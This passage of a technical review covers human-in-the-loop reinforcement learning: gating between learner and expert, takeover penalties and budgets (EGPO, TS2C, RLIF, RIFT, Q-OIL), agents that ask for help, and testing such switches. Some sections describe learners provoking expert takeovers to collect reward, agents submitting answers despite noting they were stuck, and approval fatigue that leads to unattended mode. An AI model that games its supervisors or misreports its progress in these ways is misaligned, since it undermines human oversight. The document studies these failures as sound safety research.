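A second experiment used real people, students who knew little or nothing about the MetaDrive driving simulator. Random delays and speed changes made their control worse. Each method trained for 20,000 steps, with three runs. RLIF and PVP are human-gated methods that also learn without a reward for the task.

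| Method | Steps that needed a person | Safety cost during training | Success in new scenes | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
| Copied decisions | 9,400 | 66 | 0% | 1.9 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% | 8.4 |

AGSA had twice the success rate of the best human-gated method, with well under half the human involvement. The learned policy still drove poorly, and its safety cost was higher than RLIF's. The low safety cost of the policy trained with copied decisions means little, because its car never got far and so had few chances to hit anything. The step count includes watching and driving but not the time people spent on their ratings and comparisons. In a survey, participants rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, against 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF.

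AGSA has no explicit penalty for using the person's time. Only a bad rating discourages unnecessary calls to the person. People were involved in 40% of the driving steps.

### Switching as a decision with prices

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, build the price into the problem. If d is the driver in control at a step, which may be the human or the machine, the cost of the step is

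cost of the action's outcome + price of using driver d + price of changing drivers.

The designer sets the two penalties. The program then uses records of what each driver did and what happened next to look for the switch with the lowest expected total. The switch depends on the state and on who was in control one step earlier. Suppose changing drivers adds 1 to the total, and having the human drive would lower it by 0.6 over the rest of the trip. The program would then keep whichever driver was already in control, so the penalty for changing drivers produces hysteresis without a second cutoff.

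In the two-layer formulation of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, the switch picks a driver, the driver picks an action, and the surroundings determine the next state. A general-purpose learning program would estimate only the overall chance that picking a certain driver in a certain state leads to each next state. Their method separately estimates how often each driver takes each action and where each action leads. When a new person joins, the program has to learn that person's habits, but it can reuse its estimates of where each action leads.

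### The optimistic rule and its regret

The program starts with no information about the drivers or the road, so it has to try both drivers to learn which is better where. Its learning rule, UCRL2-MC, does this by using optimistic estimates. Before each episode, it calculates the observed frequencies and puts a margin of uncertainty around each one. The width of the margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times narrower. The program then uses the most favourable probabilities within these margins and works backwards from the last step to find the best plan.

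Suppose the machine has driven in heavy traffic a thousand times, at an average cost of 3 with a plausible range of 2.8 to 3.2. The human has done so four times, with a plausible range of 1 to 9. The program compares the lower ends of the two ranges, 2.8 and 1, and calls the human. More data will push the lower end of the human's range above 2.8 and stop the calls if the human's true cost is 5, or confirm that the human is the better driver if it is 2.

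*Regret* is the total cost of the switches that the program used, minus the total cost of the best possible switch over the same period. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average excess cost per step shrinks towards zero. For example, regret that grows with the square root of the number of steps might be 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 2,000 after 40,000, which halves the excess cost per step from 0.1 to 0.05. Always using the same driver gives linear regret if a better switch exists, because the excess cost per step never shrinks.

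Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. This bound guarantees little over runs of realistic length. Their simulated road had about 1,875 states and three actions, with 10 steps per episode and 200,000 steps in total. For a run of that size, the main term of the bound is about 14.5 million, even without its constant and logarithm, while the worst possible driving cost is only 2 million. The main term would fall below the worst possible cost after about 10 million steps.

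In the simulation, the penalty was 10 for hitting a car, 4 for a stone and 2 for grass. The machine had trained on empty roads. The simulated human steered towards the cell that seemed to have the lowest penalty, but misjudged the penalties at random. This driver was worse than the machine on empty roads and better in heavy traffic. The program learned to use the machine on quiet roads and switch to the human as traffic grew, and its regret was sublinear. With a single human, it did about as well as UCRL2, a general-purpose learning rule. With ten humans and shared knowledge of the road, it did much better than UCRL2. This fits the theory, because the main terms of its regret bound for those ten drivers add up to less than half of UCRL2's.

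Regret averages crashes in with smaller errors. An optimistic program deliberately gives control to drivers it knows little about, even in dangerous states, and the theorem does not limit the number of accidents while the program learns. The rule therefore suits simulators and tasks where mistakes do little harm, but would be a bad choice where the aim is zero catastrophes, as in HIRL.

The analysis also assumes that neither driver changes. A learner in training keeps changing, so the program's early observations of it soon become outdated. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues leave joint training of the drivers and the switch to future work.

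### Learned recovery on a real robot

The two UniIntervene methods use triggers based on estimated value, so they need some record of which attempts succeeded. An automatic recovery takes over first, with a person as backup.

In Deng and colleagues' original UniIntervene (June 2026), a stall in estimated progress shows that something is wrong but not where the robot should go. The program therefore keeps a record of earlier takeovers, each stored as a pair of states: one in which the robot was stuck, and a promising one that it reached later in the same attempt. If a memory module catches on the edge of its slot, the program finds the most similar stuck state in the record and takes the matching promising state as its goal, perhaps with the module held straight above the slot. A second policy, which has learned to copy the movements from stuck states to their matching promising states, steers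 the arm there.

Across five tasks, average success was 7 percentage points higher than when a person timed the takeovers (the paper's "8.6%" is the relative improvement). A rival method that triggered takeovers after signs of failure scored 4 points lower than the human-timed method, and it had a person in control for 24.6% of steps. It fell furthest behind the human-timed method on inserting the memory module, where a near miss looks almost the same as success.

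When Deng and colleagues removed the remembered goals, success on two tasks fell from 95% to 85%, even though the program detected the need for help exactly as well as before. Relying on memory limits the method, because the memory may hold nothing similar to a new kind of failure.

Lin and colleagues' UniIntervene++ (October 2026), which updates its value estimates during training, chooses between leaving the learner in control, correcting the arm's path and running a scripted routine. Each choice runs for a stretch of k steps and then earns

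discounted task reward − price of calling help − price for a long stretch.

The program moves its estimate for that choice towards this amount plus γ^k times the best estimate available afterwards. The penalties work as they do in the two-layer method, but the estimates adjust as the learner changes.

The same comparison returns control to the learner. Suppose the scripted routine has a value of 0.80 and calling it carries a penalty of 0.05, which leaves a net value of 0.75. The routine takes over from a beginner with a value of 0.20. Once training raises the learner's value to 0.76, the learner keeps control, although the routine is still slightly better. Without the penalty, the routine would continue to act and the learner would get less practice.

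UniIntervene++ uses the periods when the learner acts unassisted as tests. The learner passes if the arm advances far enough along a demonstrated path and stays close to it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, while safety failures or large deviations shorten it. Lin and colleagues kept these tests in every version that had a switch, so their experiments do not show how much the tests contributed.

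Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. The learners did better than those of the original UniIntervene on four of the five tasks and slightly worse at wiping a whiteboard. The kind of help made a larger difference than the switch. Without the scripted routine, success on the two tasks in the ablation fell to zero, and without the path correction it fell to about half. In one example, the gripper closed but missed the ring. A rival method guided the arm back to the demonstrated path and continued without it, whereas the scripted routine opened the gripper and tried again.

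People controlled only a few steps, mostly early in training, when the learner was more likely to get into unsafe states. But a person can only step in if they notice the danger, so somebody presumably still had to watch the robot. Neither paper measures how much attention this took, so the published figures show that people did far less steering but not how much of their time the methods saved.

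### Language-model agents that call a person

Language-model agents face a similar choice when they answer research questions or write software. ReHAC, which Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, introduced, is an early learned rule. A small language model reads the history of a task and gives each next step to either a person or an agent, which was GPT-3.5 in their tests. Training used recorded sessions in which people and the agent shared the work, and maximised

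task score − λ × (number of steps by the person).

With λ = 0.08, having the person take a step is worthwhile only if it raises the expected score by more than 8 points out of 100. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia searches, the rule assigned about half of the steps to the stand-in for a person, or roughly two per question. On a database task, it assigned only 4% of the steps to the stand-in, or one step in every four tasks.

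In tests with real people on HotpotQA, ReHAC earned a higher reward than an agent instructed to decide for itself when to call a person. ReHAC used about 30% more human steps than that agent at λ = 0.06 and about 20% fewer at λ = 0.1. A version that imitated good allocations from the records did well on the training questions but poorly on new ones.

Most of the other experiments used GPT-4 in place of the person. This is a fairly minor limitation, because a rule trained with GPT-4 did better with real people than one trained on human data at two of the three penalties for using human help. Feng and colleagues suggest that differences between individuals made the human data harder to learn from. A more serious limitation is that they assume the person is better than the agent, which is now doubtful for many tasks because agents have improved.

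Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, present Empower, a method that uses existing text, without human ratings or task rewards, to train an assistant to step aside at important decisions. It maximises the person's *empowerment*, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want. A simulated programmer's success rate on difficult coding problems was on average 192% higher (almost three times as high) with this assistant than with one trained by ordinary imitation. The simulation does not show how real programmers would respond.

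Agents released by spring 2026 were still bad at choosing when to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five pieces of essential information from each of 300 software and database tasks, or made them unclear. An agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about this information. The agent keeps control throughout, but it still has to decide when to involve someone else, as it would if it were handing over control. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

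| Model and type of task | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
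| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

Part of the collapse comes from the design of the test. A task has 3.8 gaps on average, and an agent has to resolve all of them to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each gap would find all of them in about 15% of attempts. The share of gaps found is therefore a better measure of judgement than the share of tasks solved, but it was also low, especially in software.

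The agents could not have asked all their questions at the start. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the task description. Agents also did not always ask when they recognised a gap. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

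Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, the trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and training on software tasks improved its questions about databases, so some of what it learned applied to both types of task.

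The size of the penalty determines how freely such a model should ask. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap earns 0.3 plus another 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55. A useless question loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above 15%. A model that maximized this reward could ask five useless questions for every useful one and still gain reward overall. A designer whose experts are busy would need a larger penalty, just as a higher λ makes ReHAC call people less often.

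## How to train on the data without making the learner dependent

A trained learner usually has to work alone, but during training it shares control with the expert and the two earn rewards together. If the program credits the learner with all of that reward, the learner may earn the most by getting into trouble so that the expert takes over.

### Why provoking a takeover can pay

In the MetaDrive simulator, a car earns 20 points for reaching its destination, plus points for progress along the road. Suppose that from a difficult junction, the learner would reach the destination half of the time and the expert 86% of the time. If we ignore discounting and the points for progress, driving properly is worth an average of 10 points, while steering at the kerb is worth 17.2 because it makes the expert take over. A learner that maximises the shared return will therefore steer at the kerb.

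Peng and colleagues call this deceiving the expert, but misplaced credit is enough to cause it, even if the learner has no concept of an expert. If the program stores the learner's rejected action with the reward that the expert's action earned, steering towards the kerb looks as good as the expert's steering. Value estimates can have the same effect if they assume that the expert will take over in the next state, because the step that leads there then looks safer than it is.

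EGPO normally limits how often the expert acts. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, the success rate in new scenes fell from 0.85 to 0.00 and the average return from 388 to 38. The expert took over extremely often during training, and the learner learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. With no expert to stop it in the tests, it left the road every time.

The success rate during training does not reveal this. From the start of training, even with the limit, EGPO's car completed about as many drives as the expert, because the expert rescued it.

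### A budget for takeovers

EGPO allows the expert 20 steps per episode, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps. It enforces this budget with a penalty whose weight it adjusts during training.

The program counts 1 for every step on which the expert acts. A separate value function N(s, a) learns to predict the discounted number of expert steps that will follow an action, in the same way that Q(s, a) predicts rewards. The learner then favours actions with a high value of

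Q(s, a) − λ·N(s, a).

The weight λ is the penalty for each expert step. It rises if the expert acts on more than 20 steps per episode on average, and otherwise falls, though never below zero. At the junction, provoking a takeover gains 7.2 points before the penalty, so a ten-step takeover results in a net loss once λ exceeds 0.72.

A simple way to adjust λ is to add a small multiple of the excess after each round of training. This tends to overshoot because λ keeps growing for as long as the learner exceeds the budget, so it can be far too high by the time takeovers are rare enough. λ then falls until the learner starts to rely on the expert again.

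EGPO uses a *PID controller* instead, a standard device in engineering for holding a quantity near a target. With the published settings, the rule is

λ = 5·(current excess) + 0.01·(sum of all excesses so far) + 0.1·(change in the excess).

Suppose the budget is 20 steps, the expert's average falls from 60 steps to 50, and the past excesses add up to 300. The excess is now 30 and has changed by −10, so λ is 150 + 3 − 1 = 152. If the average then drops to 20, the first term becomes zero and λ is close to zero. The penalty therefore responds at once, while the simple rule would keep the weight it had built up. With the simple rule, success was 0.67 instead of 0.85, and training was highly unstable.

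### Learning from the expert's steps

A limit on takeovers discourages the learner from causing them but doesn't teach it what to do in the situations where they happened. The expert's steps contain that information, but ordinary reinforcement learning can misuse it.

Suppose the expert brakes behind a queue of cars, and the learner's network estimates the value of braking at 30. The data contain no examples of accelerating there, so the network's estimate for accelerating is unreliable and might be 45. The learner picks the action with the higher estimate, so it accelerates. While the expert is in control, the data never include the crash that would correct the estimate.

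*Conservative Q-learning*, a method for learning from recordings, reduces this problem. In EGPO, the program adds an extra term to the error that training minimises, calculated only over states where the expert acted:

3 · (average Q of the learner's actions − average Q of the expert's actions).

Minimising this term lowers the 45 and raises the 30, while the ordinary update keeps both estimates tied to the observed rewards. The learner comes to prefer the expert's action in these states and learns from rewards in all other states.

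Without the extra term, success fell by 0.05 to 0.80. That drop is smaller than the variation of 0.08 between training runs of that version, so it is weak evidence that the term improves the final result. Peng and colleagues also found training less stable without the term. Using the term assumes that the expert's action is better than the learner's, which is reasonable for EGPO's strong driving program but often wrong for human supervisors.

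### A fixed price for each takeover

TS2C, the method of Xue and colleagues, has no budget and no controller. It subtracts a fixed penalty of 1 from the reward when the next state triggers a takeover. The learner's value estimate moves towards

r − T(s′) + γ·Q(s′, a′),

leaving out a small bonus for varied behaviour. The next action a′ comes from the mixed policy, so the estimate includes the benefit of the expert's help. The penalty works against that benefit.

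This formula penalizes the step before a takeover and every expert step except the last. A ten-step takeover therefore loses the agent 10 points in total, more than the 7.2 it would gain at the junction. A five-step takeover loses it only 5, so provoking one would still raise its total reward. Xue and colleagues note that the penalty may need adjusting for tasks with a different reward scale.

The penalty discourages frequent takeovers because they make the training data less like the learner's own behaviour. Removing it made the learner clearly worse. The experiments did not compare a fixed penalty with a budget while keeping everything else the same. A budget is easier to set when the designer knows how much help is acceptable, but its penalty can drop to zero when expert use is below the limit, whereas TS2C penalizes every expert step.

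SAILR's penalty is harsher because it also ends the learner's episode. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, uses a gentler penalty that covers several steps before a human takeover. The last step gets the largest penalty, and earlier steps get smaller ones because they are less certain to have contributed to the problem. If the last step's penalty is 0.1 and the penalty halves with each step back, the two steps before it get 0.05 and 0.025. Penalizing earlier steps helps account for mistakes that the human noticed late.

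*Res-HIL* penalises only the first few takeovers in each episode, because the penalties from many takeovers could outweigh its sparse task reward. The drawback is that later takeovers carry no such penalty.

### Takeovers as the only source of reward

EGPO still reached a success rate of 0.79 with all task rewards set to zero, so a learner can learn a lot from takeovers alone. *RLIF* (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses takeovers as its reward signal. It assigns −1 to the step that leads to a takeover and 0 to every other step, including the expert's own, then trains on all the steps with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

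If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, RLIF penalizes the learner for the step before the driver braked. This penalty also lowers the estimated value of the earlier choices that led there, so the learner can learn to slow down earlier even though the driver never demonstrated this. The learner also gains little by provoking a takeover, because it gets no reward for the expert's success.

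Luo and colleagues assume that people can often recognise a mistake without knowing the best correction. Their simulated supervisor has one policy for acting and a separate value function Q_ref for judging:

probability of a takeover = p if Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + m, otherwise 1 − p.

The margin m is how much worse the learner's action may be than the expert's. With p = 0.95, the supervisor misses one in 20 bad actions and interrupts one in 20 acceptable ones.

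The RLIF experiments used a simulated robot hand that turns a pen and two simulated walking robots. A score of 100 matches a reference expert's performance. The table covers the strongest and weakest supervisors for each task.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
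| Walker2d | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With weak experts, RLIF's learner far outperformed its teacher because it learned from the timing of the takeovers. On Walker2d with the weakest expert, making the takeovers random reduced the score from 103 to 19, and in a separate test the learner got worse as Q_ref became less accurate. RLIF therefore needs a supervisor who can judge well when to take over, even if they aren't skilled at the task.

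The comparison favours RLIF somewhat, because HG-DAgger's takeovers in these tests came from a disagreement rule rather than from Q_ref. Even so, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers beat RLIF on Walker2d with the strongest expert, scoring 113.

A person then supervised a real robot arm that had to use camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm succeeded in every test after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes in total. On a cloth-unfolding task, it reached 95% success after seven rounds. Results with other supervisors have been much weaker, as in the driving experiment by Xue, An and Yan.

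### RLIF's bound

Luo and colleagues also bound how far RLIF's learner can fall short of the best policy. Let J_ref be the expected return of the policy behind Q_ref and J_E that of the expert. Let e be the share of the learner's states in which its action differs from the expert's, or from the reference policy's if that share is larger. If the learner finds a policy that maximises RLIF's reward, then

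shortfall ≤ (best return − the larger of J_ref and J_E) + m·e/(1 − γ).

DAgger's bound uses J_E where RLIF's uses the larger of J_ref and J_E. If the best return is 100, J_ref is 90, J_E is 85, m = 0.1, e = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term of each bound is 5, so RLIF's shortfall is at most 15 and DAgger's is at most 20.

In this example, RLIF guarantees a return of 85, the same as the expert's. In general, the theorem cannot guarantee that the learner will outperform the expert. It assumes that the expert's policy is among those that maximise RLIF's reward, so a learner that copied the expert would satisfy all the conditions. The evidence that RLIF can outperform a weak expert comes from the experiments.

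### What avoiding takeovers leaves undecided

A learner trained only to avoid takeovers can become timid. Pronovost and colleagues saw this in a moon lander they trained with RLIF. In another of their tests, a half-cheetah trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly. A learner can also end up doing only what its supervisor tolerates, such as staying behind slow traffic.

Pronovost and colleagues analysed this with the simplest kind of takeover, an emergency stop, where the supervisor ends the run and demonstrates nothing. The learner finds out only that something was wrong, and how much it learns from this depends on when the stops happen. If the supervisor stops the run after every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops, but if the supervisor does so after just one bad action in one state, a huge number of policies avoid the stop,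 and many of them are useless.

They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The possible points form a many-sided solid. The stop rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies with the fewest stops fill one face of the solid, which may be as small as a single corner. Avoiding stops brings the learner to this face but does not determine where on the face it ends up.

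The main theorem shows what does. Suppose the learner minimises

stop rate + ω · (average difference from a reference policy q),

where the difference is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If some policy avoids all stops, then as ω shrinks towards zero the result is the same as solving a new task. In this task the learner may use only policies that never trigger a stop, and each action earns log q(a|s), plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied.

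RLIF's algorithm already includes a bonus for varied behaviour, which amounts to a reference policy that gives every action the same probability, and so the same reward. Among the policies that avoid stops, the most varied one therefore scores highest, whether or not it lands the craft.

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), uses the learner's starting policy, usually trained by behaviour cloning, as the reference. Suppose this policy, when near the ground, descends slowly with probability 0.6 and hovers with probability 0.1, and neither action triggers a stop. Descending scores log 0.6 = −0.51 and hovering scores log 0.1 = −2.30, so RIFT favours descending.

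They also prove that fine-tuning towards the starting policy never leads to more stops than that policy had, but this doesn't guarantee success at the task. In one test, the starting policy had learned only from stops and succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate. The method needs information about the task that the stops don't provide.

The next experiments tested unreliable stops on the moon lander, using the rule that stops actions much worse than the expert's. The table gives the share of successful landings.

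| Fault in the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 99% of the required stops missing | 20% | 95% |
| A false stop in 99% of normal runs | 59% | 61% |

Late stops ruined RLIF because the penalty fell on the wrong steps. False stops were the only fault that seriously harmed RIFT, because they end runs before the learner can see what comes later. All the supervisors were programs, and training took 2.5 million steps, or almost 140 hours at five decisions a second. The results fit the theory but don't show that RIFT would work within the time a person can give.

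The experiments also showed a problem with recording a stop as the true end of the task, which makes the learner lose all value from later steps. In a test with no penalty, this alone made the learner avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore ends the run but still counts the estimated value of the next state. SAILR deliberately treats the stop as the end of the task, because it aims to train a learner that never triggers the switch.

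### A bonus for following the expert's lead

Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives the expert's steps a small bonus instead of penalising the steps before them. The bonus encourages the learner to try what the expert did. Exploration researchers call this *optimism*, because the learner overestimates the value of a promising action until it has tried it.

An ordinary bonus for expert steps would bring back the dependence problem. Suppose each expert step earns a bonus of 0.025, a takeover lasts ten steps, and completing the task earns 1. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses are worth about 0.24 at the start of the takeover. An ordinary value function would credit nearly all of this to the mistake that caused the takeover, so the mistake would look almost a quarter as valuable as completing the task.

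Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, which move towards different targets:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) → r + bonus + γ·Q_task(s′, a′).

The learner chooses actions by Q_opt, but both training targets use Q_task to estimate future value. A bonus therefore raises the value of the expert's own action but not the values of earlier actions. The next action a′ comes from the learner's policy, so Q_task also estimates what the learner could achieve from there without help.

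The bonus is small enough that better evidence can override it. If the human's way of grasping a can has an estimated value of 0.60 and the learner's own way has 0.61, the bonus raises the human's value to 0.625, so the learner tries the human's way. If practice then raises the estimated value of the learner's own grasp to 0.70, the learner goes back to it. Q-OIL also copies the human's actions directly, but with a low weight of 0.1.

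Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself, because steps with a bonus make up less and less of the data as takeovers become rare. But the old steps keep their bonus, so a slight preference for the human's actions could remain in the states where takeovers happened.

### Q-OIL's results

In the simulated tasks that four people supervised, Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest takeovers, while RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. On a real robot arm, one person supervised dropping a pen into a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher there than that of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

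The most informative test used two-armed robots controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. This model stayed fixed, and the learner added small corrections to its actions. The rival method was Q-OIL without the bonus, so the comparison isolates the effect of optimism.

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human control without bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
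|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle result comes from 30 attempts and is too large to be explained by luck in the tests, but chance could explain the gap in the coffee result, which comes from only ten attempts per method.

In simulation, Q-OIL performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single value function, success fell as the bonus grew. In a small grid world, the single function spread the bonus over every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck on its way to the goal.

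Q-OIL's advantage also depends on how often the supervisor succeeds. When the simulated supervisor never failed, most methods did well, and copying worked about as well as anything else. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, which succeeded in 42–58% of their own attempts. Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL needs a task reward, although a simple success signal is enough.

### How the methods treat each kind of step

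All these methods can start from the same recordings. They differ in how they treat the learner's steps where the expert did not intervene, the steps just before a takeover, and the expert's own steps.

| Method | Learner's unchallenged steps | Steps just before a takeover | Expert's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Not used | Copied as correct |
| EGPO | Task reward | Task reward, minus a price for the expert steps that follow | Task reward; expert's action favoured over the learner's; each step counts towards the budget |
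| TS2C | Task reward | Task reward minus 1 | Task reward, minus 1 if the takeover continues |
| RLIF | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| RIFT | 0, plus a pull towards the starting policy | −1, plus the same pull | None after an emergency stop |
| Q-OIL | Task reward | Task reward, with no penalty or bonus | Task reward plus a bonus; lightly copied |

If the expert is strong and there is a task reward, it is reasonable to favour the expert's actions, as EGPO does. If the corrections are clumsy but the robot can detect success, Q-OIL is the better choice, because its learner can discard poor corrections. If there is no reward, the choice depends on the supervisor's timing. RLIF needs takeovers that come soon after mistakes, while RIFT can work with late or missing ones if the learner starts with a policy that already has some skill at the task.

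## How to test a switch

A switch can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the peg experiment by Hoque and colleagues, LazyDAgger's learner succeeded twice as often as SafeDAgger's when each worked alone. When a human was available to help after training, the order reversed: SafeDAgger succeeded 17 times in 20 and LazyDAgger 11 times in 20. The second gap could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that SafeDAgger's robot got more help. It called the human 4.0 times per successful attempt, compared with 1.7 times for LazyDAgger's, and frequent help can make up for a weak learner.

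### The procedure

1. Before training, define what counts as an accident, and decide whether the finished learner will work alone or with the expert on call.
2. During training, log every accident, who was in control at the time, and the start and end of every takeover. Log all the time people spend, including the time they spend watching.
3. At regular intervals, save a copy of the learner, stop it from learning further and test it alone in new situations.
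4. Test the same copy with the expert available.
5. Stage dangerous situations and count how many the switch catches.
6. Repeat the training with other cutoffs, other experts and new random starting points.

Letting a learner act alone during a test can damage a physical robot. Experimenters can run the test in a simulator first, then on the robot with a person at an emergency stop, and count every stop as a failure.

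| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Accidents during training | Whether the learner is safe, or the expert rescued it |
| Success alone | The harm done during training |
| Success with the expert available | How much of the work the expert did |
| Intervention rate over time | Why the rate changed |
| Number of takeovers | How long each one lasted |
| Human time | How tiring or frustrating the work was |

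The number of takeovers and the intervention rate can give different impressions of the same training run. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in a bag, their method needed 17 takeovers, 53% fewer than the rival method's 36. The intervention rate, which is the share of steps under human control, was only 28% lower because the takeovers were longer.

Published figures for human effort often leave out the time people spend watching. *Easy-IIL* (2026), for example, divides human actions by all actions in the data, so someone who watches a robot for an hour and steers it for one minute has an intervention rate of under 2%. *Easy-IIL* also uses a questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Recording how long robots wait for help also helps when there are several robots per person. In Hoque and colleagues'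 three-robot study, the average wait was 26 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 37 to 38 with the other two machine gates.

### When the intervention rate falls

If the intervention rate falls from 10% to 2% during training, the learner may have improved, or the switch may have started to miss dangerous situations. This can happen when an ensemble's networks come to predict the same wrong action, or when a human supervisor starts to trust the learner too much.

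The saved copies help tell these explanations apart. Later copies should do better alone if the learner has improved, while accidents per step of learner control should rise if the switch has become less sensitive. A plot over time is better than a single average. In Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner experiment, the death rate jumped briefly several times before the Blocker's lasting failure, and an average over the whole run would hide those warnings.

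Experimenters can also keep a fixed set of recorded dangerous situations and run every new version of the switch on it. If the switch evaluates proposed actions, each record needs the original dangerous action as well as the state. Otherwise an improved learner may propose a safe action, and the switch will correctly do nothing, so the test won't show whether it would have caught the dangerous one.

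The intervention rate reveals very little about methods that keep requests or takeovers near a target, such as ThriftyDAgger and UOPD.

### Missed and needless takeovers

A takeover is *missed* when the switch leaves the learner in control in a dangerous situation, and *needless* when the switch calls the expert although the learner would have managed. When danger is rare, even an accurate switch makes far more needless takeovers than necessary ones.

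Suppose a learner takes a million steps and one step in 100,000 is dangerous, which is about how often Saunders and colleagues' agent attempted catastrophes in Pong after learning to avoid them. Suppose also that the switch makes the wrong decision on 1% of dangerous steps and 1% of safe steps.

| | Expert takes over | Learner keeps control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous steps | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
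| Safe steps | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

The switch catches 9.9 of the 10 dangers on average, but only about one takeover in 1,000 is necessary. It interrupts the learner about every 100 steps, or every 20 seconds at five steps a second. Half of the takeovers would be necessary if the switch raised a false alarm on only one safe step in 100,000. On a real robot, false alarms tend to occur on several steps in a row, so experimenters should count whole takeovers as well as steps.

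Overall accuracy hides the problem. This switch is right on 99% of steps, but a switch that never calls the expert is right on 99.999%. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoided relying on accuracy when they fitted their model of human takeovers. They chose the settings that best balanced the share of real takeovers the model found against the share of its takeover predictions that were correct. Its predictions were correct 17.5% of the time, about twice the 8.4% achieved by random guessing at the human takeover rate.

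Needless takeovers can eventually cause missed ones if people stop paying attention. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) studies a gate that holds an AI agent's commands for human approval. It describes this problem in OpenClaw, a platform for such agents, where users turn on unattended mode once approval requests arrive faster than they can read them.

In a simulator, testers can check whether a takeover was needed by returning to the point where it began and letting the learner continue alone several times. Similar trials can help decide when to hand control back. If the learner repeatedly copes, the takeover was unnecessary for safety, though the expert's actions may still have been useful training data. With a physical robot, people can review a random sample of takeovers instead.

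Random review is a poor way to find missed takeovers. If one step in 100,000 is dangerous, a reviewer would have to check about 100,000 steps to find each danger, and the switch may have caught that one. Testers can stage dangers to get enough cases, for example by placing a foam obstacle in a robot's path. But staged tests cover only the dangers the designer thought of, so every real accident should be added to the test set.

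### How little a clean record proves

If each episode has an accident with probability p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Episodes without an accident | Highest accident rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
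| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the accident rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without an accident, or 250 hours of driving if each lasts five minutes. If one accident occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 episodes. The same calculation applies to missed takeovers, so a switch that catches all ten staged dangers could still miss a quarter of them in the long run.

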